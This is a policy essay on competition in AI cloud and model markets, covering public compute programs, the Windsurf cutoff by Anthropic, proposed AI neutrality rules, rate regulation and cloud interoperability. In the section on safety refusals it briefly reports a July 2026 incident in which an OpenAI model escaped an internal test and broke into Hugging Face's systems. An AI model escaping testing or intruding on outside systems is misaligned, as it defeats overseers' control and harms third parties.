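Suppose a private cloud company rents out a chip for $4 an hour, and a public cloud offers the same chip for $2.50. If moving costs a customer the equivalent of 50 cents an hour, the private company cannot charge more than $3 without giving that customer a reason to leave. If moving costs $2 an hour, the customer stays even at $4. The public cloud also needs spare capacity, since a private company can ignore the prices of a competitor that is always full.

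Competition can improve the public service as well. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a study of Minneapolis, where the city's garbage collection became more productive after private collectors began to compete with it. They expect a public cloud to increase competition only slightly, but to give researchers affordable computing power and make its supply more resilient.

When a government buys time on Amazon's servers and gives it to researchers, the researchers benefit, but the market gains no new supplier, and the money strengthens a company whose power the policy should reduce. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, call this outsourced provision and distinguish it from networks of publicly funded universities, state investment in AI companies, and public options, which a government both funds and runs. The table compares several programs.

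| Program | Owner of the machines | Scale or budget | Users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Private companies and public laboratories | Relies largely on corporate donations | Researchers | Still a pilot in March 2026, with a bill to extend it pending |
| CalCompute (California) | Public, preferably the University of California | No funding in the 2025 law | Mainly researchers | Plan due by January 2027 |
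| AI Research Resource (UK) | Universities | £500 million for the first stage | Researchers | In use since 2024 |
| IndiaAI | Private companies | More than 18,000 AI chips | Researchers and businesses | Three-year discounts announced in 2025 |
| AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (Japan) | National research institute | Up to 600,000 computing points a year per group | Public and commercial research groups | Built in 2018, with a second upgrade announced by 2025 |
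| EuroHPC (Europe) | A coalition of states | Nine supercomputers | Researchers and startups | In use in 2025, with more machines planned |

The Japanese system comes closest to a public option for businesses. A research group can start with about $1,400 worth of computing points, and the annual limit is roughly $840,000. The limit may be enough for a startup's experiments, but training GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million, so a leading AI developer could not use the system to negotiate a lower price from Amazon.

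India's program is larger than many public systems, but private companies own the chips and the government gives priority to the lowest bidders. Sitaraman and Parek report concerns that this encourages companies to supply old equipment. Britain's program provides new machines, but only to researchers, so it puts little pressure on the prices businesses pay.

The American pilot combines public computers, many of them at national laboratories, with services from companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Narechania and Sitaraman want any permanent version to be a true public option rather than a contract to buy more capacity from the leading cloud companies. California is at an earlier stage. Its 2025 law, SB 53, calls for a plan for CalCompute, but made even the planning conditional on later funding.

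*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) argues on security grounds for combining public ownership of parts of the AI stack with utility-style regulation. A government that relies on a few contractors has less power to supervise or replace them. As an example of this risk, Ramzanali describes how Microsoft used staff in China for nearly a decade to support a cloud service for American agencies, including the Defense Department.

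Public ownership of a data center reduces this dependence only partly, because the government still has to buy chips. Britain chose Intel chips for its Dawn supercomputer partly to avoid being locked into Nvidia's software. Attempts to reduce reliance on other countries have a similar limit. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that most products sold as a way to gain national control of AI depend on foreign technology.

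### Buying data centers after a crash

The main weakness of existing public programs is their small scale. Ramzanali reports that five large American technology companies expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, mostly in data centers and chips. The first stage of Britain's program cost about a thousandth of that.

Ramzanali's March 2026 paper suggests a cheaper way to build a public cloud. If the AI boom ends in a crash, smaller cloud companies and the special-purpose companies that own some data centers may go bankrupt. Congress could let national laboratories and state computing programs buy their "stranded" data centers, which no longer earn enough to justify their cost. The National AI Research Resource could then make the computers available. Public buyers would have to avoid bidding up prices.

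This would also keep Amazon, Microsoft and Google from increasing their market shares by buying the same data centers from smaller rivals, which are the companies most likely to fail in the crash. But private computing would probably be cheap after a crash too, so the public cloud would have little immediate effect on prices. It would matter more several years later, if demand recovered and only a few private companies remained.

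By then, much of the equipment might be obsolete. Suppose a government pays $200 million for a data center that cost $1 billion to build, including $600 million for chips. If it has to replace the chips three years later for $600 million, it will have spent $800 million, not counting electricity or staff. Financial analysts disagree about how quickly AI chips lose their value. Buildings and power connections last longer, so a government might do better to bid for those and treat any use it gets from the old chips as a bonus.

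A public cloud also needs steady funding and skilled staff. Sitaraman and Parek consider this the main drawback of public options, and note that Britain cut funding for its computing program after the 2024 election, though the new government later showed renewed interest in expanding it. Outsourcing is faster, but it leaves officials with less of the technical knowledge they need to negotiate or regulate. The American national laboratories know how to run very large computers, so they are more plausible operators than a new agency. But they usually serve scientists, and a cloud that competes with Amazon would also have to serve businesses that expect constant availability and quick technical support.

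## Equal treatment, regulated prices and interoperability

The leading proposals for regulating AI companies without breaking them up would stop model and cloud companies from favoring some customers over others, and would make it easier for customers to leave. Price controls, the traditional remedy for a natural monopoly, have fewer supporters and would be harder to apply.

### Serving everyone and treating customers alike

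A duty to serve and a nondiscrimination rule prevent different harms. A ferry company that turns away every truck treats all truck owners alike but breaks a duty to serve. If it instead carries one owner's truck for $50 and charges that owner's competitor $90 for an identical truck, it serves both but discriminates.

*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), prepared for a Senate hearing in July, traces equal treatment in American communications to Samuel Morse's telegraph company. In its 1846 bylaws, the company promised to send messages in order of arrival, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station", with an exception for government messages in emergencies. One aim was to curb speculators who profited by getting news before other traders. New York put the principle into law in 1848, and Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone".

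For decades AT&T fought to keep other companies' equipment off its telephone network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ended that practice in its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, which Ramzanali credits with enabling the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem. *Carterfone* is a close precedent for the AI proposals because it protected companies that built products on someone else's network. But an application developer can choose among several model companies, while AT&T's customers had no other telephone company.

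### The Windsurf case

Windsurf sells a coding assistant, which writes and reviews software on request. In early 2025 it depended on Claude models from Anthropic, which also sold a competing assistant, Claude Code. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) uses Windsurf's later dealings with Anthropic as its main evidence that model companies need a nondiscrimination rule.

By April 2025 Windsurf had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the companies had reached a deal. Less than a month later, before any official announcement, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to its Claude 3 Sonnet models. Some frustrated users left for competing products.

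Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was prioritizing capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan add a possible third motive, the benefit to Anthropic of weakening a competitor of Claude Code.

Later events fit Anthropic's explanation somewhat better. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another maker of coding assistants, bought the rest of the company. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including Claude, even though it still competed with Claude Code. But the episode showed other startups that a supplier could cut them off within days, whatever its motive.

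### How a neutrality rule would apply

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a federal law against "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination between similarly situated customers. It would cover prices, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to particular versions of a model. A provider could still sell faster service at a higher price if it offered that choice fairly. The provider's own applications and the companies it had invested in would count as customers. OpenAI's startup fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, a legal application that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a reason to favor Harvey over other legal startups.

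Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that the rule would have protected Windsurf, which is likely but not certain. The draft does not define "similarly situated", so Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same situation as an independent coding startup. That argument would have been weak while the deal was only a press report, but stronger after a sale. The issue could return with Cursor, a larger coding assistant. In January 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of Claude through Cursor by xAI, a competing model company. In May, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reported that xAI's owner, SpaceX, would probably buy Cursor.

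Anthropic's other defense, limited capacity, would have conflicted with the draft's specific ban on rationing scarce computing power in a way that favors a provider's own products, investments or partners. A provider could still ration by a neutral method, such as cutting every customer's limit by 10%.

The draft leaves enforcement open. Congress could give the job to the Federal Trade Commission, the FCC or a new agency, and also let states and injured companies sue. Speed would matter more than the choice of agency, since a startup given five days' notice that it will lose access needs an order restoring it while the dispute continues.

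The rule's breadth is a bigger problem. It has no size threshold, and its definition of a foundation model includes almost any AI component that uses statistical methods to turn inputs into outputs. Read literally, the rule would cover a two-person company that sells a spam filter. It also bans bundling a model with any product that isn't needed to provide it, which could stop Google from selling Gemini and Gmail together.

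Price squeezes would be hard to prevent even with a well-drafted rule. In the earlier example, a model company charges a startup $8 a month per user and sells its own chatbot for $7. The company can technically comply by charging its chatbot division $8 too and letting the division lose $1 on every user. To stop this, officials would have to check whether the chatbot's retail price covered its costs, which is close to regulating prices.

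Critics can also point out that customers do switch providers. OpenAI's share of spending on model access fell from half in late 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40%, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a "serial monopoly", in which one temporary leader follows another, can still do lasting damage. This reply is convincing about sudden cutoffs, because a startup that is cut off may fail before the next leader arrives. It is less convincing about prices, because a leader that overcharges loses customers to its successor.

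### Discrimination that customers cannot see

Windsurf knew that it had lost access, but worse service can be harder to notice. In *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), Besanson and Celani argue that a model company is more likely to harm competitors through slower responses, more errors, tighter limits or delayed features than by cutting them off. Because competitors make its platform more useful, the company may prefer to weaken them rather than drive them out.

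Suppose a startup's coding assistant sends a provider's model 200 requests, one after another, to complete a task. An extra 0.4 seconds per request adds 80 seconds, and users may conclude that the startup's product is worse. The startup cannot see its place in the queue or how quickly the provider serves its own application.

A customer's service may be slower than the provider's own application for innocent reasons. The provider may run its application in the same building as the model, so its requests travel a shorter distance. Heavy demand, safety checks and protection against abuse can also slow the customer's service.

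Besanson and Celani propose an audit that compares similar requests from the same region, under the same load and at the same level of service. It would flag a gap of more than about 15% in the slowest response times, or in the rate of refused requests, if the gap lasted for seven days and the provider had no documented reason for it. If the startup's slow requests take 2.4 seconds and the provider's own take 2.0, the gap is 20%. But if being in the same building saves the provider 0.2 seconds, the fair comparison is 2.4 with 2.2, a gap of 9%, which the audit would not flag.

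The result therefore depends on an adjustment that the provider is best placed to calculate, so auditors would need access to its internal records. Besanson and Celani would also audit how models choose outside services, since an AI assistant that books travel, for example, could steer users toward the provider's commercial partners. They would impose these duties only where there is strong evidence that a company has gatekeeper power. This avoids the spam filter problem but means officials must also prove that the company has such power.

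### Discounts and published prices in the cloud

Cloud companies discriminate more openly, through private discounts. Suppose Amazon gives a business 20% off for promising to buy computing worth $10 million a year at list prices. The business pays $8 million. If it moves $2 million of that work to Google and loses the discount, it still pays Amazon $8 million for the rest, so Google would have to do the work for free to match the original deal.

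Ramzanali's cloud blueprint would ban these commitment discounts, along with the free credits cloud companies give startups. France's competition authority has warned that customers receive credits just as they make long-term technical choices. The blueprint would also ban bundling cloud services with unrelated products. Amazon reportedly made WarnerMedia extend its cloud contract before it could launch HBO Max on Amazon's Fire TV devices.

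Under the blueprint, cloud companies would have to publish their prices and discounts, as railroads did after the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. This would help customers compare offers and detect favoritism. But in a market with three large sellers, published prices also help the sellers watch each other. Google has less to gain from a price cut if Amazon can see and match it the same day. A ban on credits would also raise costs for startups at first. A narrower rule could let cloud companies offer volume discounts to everyone on the same terms, but stop them from withdrawing the whole discount when a customer moves some of its work to a competitor.

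### Refusing customers for safety reasons

A strict duty to serve would make it difficult for a model company to refuse a customer who wants help with a cyberattack, or to give a powerful new model to a few vetted users first. A model company may have to do these things, whereas a telegraph company could usually send a message without asking how the recipient would use it. A nondiscrimination rule causes less conflict, because a provider can refuse dangerous customers as long as it applies the same standard to everyone.

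Ramzanali and Rajan intend to allow such refusals, but their draft does so imperfectly. It clearly lets providers turn away companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or on government sanctions lists. On misuse, it says only that nothing in the law requires providers to protect against malicious activity. It presumably should say that nothing in the law prevents them from doing so.

Staged releases are harder to judge. A provider could cite safety to justify giving early access both to security researchers, who need it to fix software flaws, and to startups in which it has invested, though only the researchers are in a different situation from ordinary customers. It helps to check whether the provider follows its own restriction. If it withholds a model from an outside coding assistant as too dangerous, it should have to explain why its own assistant can offer the same abilities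 to the public. It may have a good reason, such as closer monitoring.

Verifying customers' identities can give providers a fairer basis for refusing service. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. Ramzanali wants Congress to order the department to finish that rule, without a related duty to report the training of large AI models. But if identity checks extended to the users of an application, its developer might have to give its customer list to a supplier that is also a competitor. The neutrality draft would bar the supplier from using such information to compete.

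Government testing could also separate safety decisions from business interests. In testimony, Ramzanali called for mandatory tests before release, citing a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If a public agency decided which models needed restricted access, providers would find it harder to disguise a refusal made for commercial reasons as a safety measure.

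### Setting a price for computing power

Under traditional rate regulation, a commission limits the provider's total revenue with a formula:

Revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (permitted return × asset base)

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, and the asset base is the money still invested in that equipment. The table applies the formula to the first year of a hypothetical cloud company with $10 billion of new assets, $2 billion of annual operating costs and a permitted return of 8%. The company sells 1.6 billion chip-hours (one chip used for one hour) a year.

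| | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $2.00bn | $2.00bn |
| Depreciation | $2.00bn | $3.33bn |
| Return on assets | $0.80bn | $0.80bn |
| Permitted revenue | $4.80bn | $6.13bn |
| Price per chip-hour | $3.00 | $3.83 |

The price rises by 28% only because the regulator expects the chips to wear out or become obsolete two years sooner. A two-year error matters far less for power lines. If $10 billion of lines last 38 years instead of 40, annual depreciation rises by about 5%, compared with 67% for the chips.

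If the regulator assumes the chips will be useful for five years and they last only three, the company will have recovered only $6 billion of its $10 billion, and someone has to bear the $4 billion loss. If it assumes three years and they last five, early customers pay too much. The regulator must also predict demand. With sales of 1.2 billion chip-hours instead of 1.6 billion, the price based on a five-year life would be $4.00.

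New chips also make it hard to regulate prices. If a new chip does twice as much work per hour at the same cost, an hour on the old chip is worth only half as much. A regulator that keeps the old chip's price at $3.00 overcharges captive customers and drives away the rest. If it cuts the price to $1.50, the company cannot recover its investment and will hesitate to buy the next generation. Models would be even harder to price, because their quality changes from one version to the next and much of their cost comes from research that may fail.

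Rate regulation already affects AI through electricity. State commissions set many utilities' prices and decide how to divide the cost of new power stations and lines among households, businesses and data centers. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on equipment for one data center and plans to recover the money over 25 years. If the data center closes after five years, $400 million will still be unrecovered, and other customers may have to pay it unless the contract makes the data center's owner responsible. Long contracts and minimum payments can reduce this risk. Ramzanali notes that federal policymakers have instead proposed voluntary commitments by data center companies to absorb price increases, while more than 100 municipalities have paused construction. For electricity, the regulators and their powers already exist, so the main question is how well they use them.

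### Leaving one provider for another

Interoperability rules are meant to make overcharging harder by helping customers move between clouds. Data portability lets a customer take its files to another cloud. Interoperability in the stricter sense lets systems on different clouds work together continuously. With both, a drug company could store data with Amazon, analyze it with Microsoft's tools and train a model on cheaper chips at CoreWeave.

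Exit fees are the easiest barrier to remove but often not the largest. At five cents a gigabyte, moving one million gigabytes costs $50,000. Rewriting the software costs $1 million if it takes ten engineers six months and each costs $200,000 a year. Shared technical standards can reduce the cost of rewriting. Kubernetes, for example, is free software that manages applications in a similar way on different clouds, though it does not cover every specialized service.

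If two model companies accept requests in the same format, a developer may be able to switch between them by changing only a few lines of code. But the new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the developer still has to test the product again. A common interface also doesn't make the alternatives equally good. Windsurf already worked with several companies' models and still lost users when it lost access to Claude.

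Europe has gone furthest in turning these ideas into law. The EU's Data Act has applied to cloud switching since September 2025. As adopted, it limits switching charges to the provider's costs and bans them from January 12, 2027. The Digital Markets Act bars designated platforms from favoring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026 that the European Commission had decided not to extend it to generative AI services. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the act, and aimed to finish them in about a year.

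Britain has relied on the threat of regulation. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Cloud services market investigation* concluded in July 2025 with a recommendation that the agency consider applying special digital-market rules to Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted commitments from both companies, which Tech Policy Press described as non-binding. According to The Stack, Amazon promised credits to cover the cost of moving data to a new provider. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Mark Boost, who runs the smaller British cloud company Civo, doubted that voluntary measures would have any real impact.

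*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped their fees for customers who leave and had begun connecting their data centers directly to competitors', starting with Google's. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to let customers move systems without extra work. The CMA plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation. The companies have made more progress on fees than on the technical barriers, which probably matter more.

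The CMA has also proposed stricter rules for Microsoft's business software, including Windows and Office. It wants to examine how Microsoft licenses that software to competing clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. The CMA must make a final decision by February 13, 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

### Lessons from telephone regulation

The United States has already applied most of these rules to telephone companies, with uneven results. In *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* (2025), Jonathan Nuechterlein and Howard Shelanski, who both worked at the FCC around 2000, consider two of the rules successful. Mandatory interconnection let customers of a new telephone company call customers of the old one, and number portability let people keep their numbers when they changed companies.

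They judge a third rule, from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a failure. It made the established local phone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors at low regulated prices. The rule led to years of lawsuits and weakened both sides' incentives to invest. New companies could make money by reselling the old network without improving it. Serious competition came from mobile and cable companies that built their own networks, and the share of American households with a landline fell from nearly 100% to about 25%.

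Nuechterlein and Shelanski also argue that interoperability rules matter less when people can use several services at once. Few households in 1900 would pay for two telephone lines, but people can easily keep two messaging apps on one phone. The same reasoning weakens the case for interoperability rules at the model layer, since Windsurf could offer 20 models side by side. It applies less to clouds, because running the same software on two of them is expensive.

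Their criticism is strongest against forced sharing at regulated prices, and they say little about nondiscrimination rules except that the record is mixed. Supporters of AI neutrality can reply that their rule resembles *Carterfone* more than the leasing system, because model companies would still set their own prices. They can add that the mobile companies that overtook the landline network benefited from interconnection and number portability.

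The reply works for a startup that adds something substantial to a model, as modem makers did to the telephone network, but less well for one that puts a new name and a simple interface on someone else's model. If officials also forced down the price of access, for example to stop price squeezes, the second kind of business could become profitable without any innovation, much as reselling landline service did after 1996.
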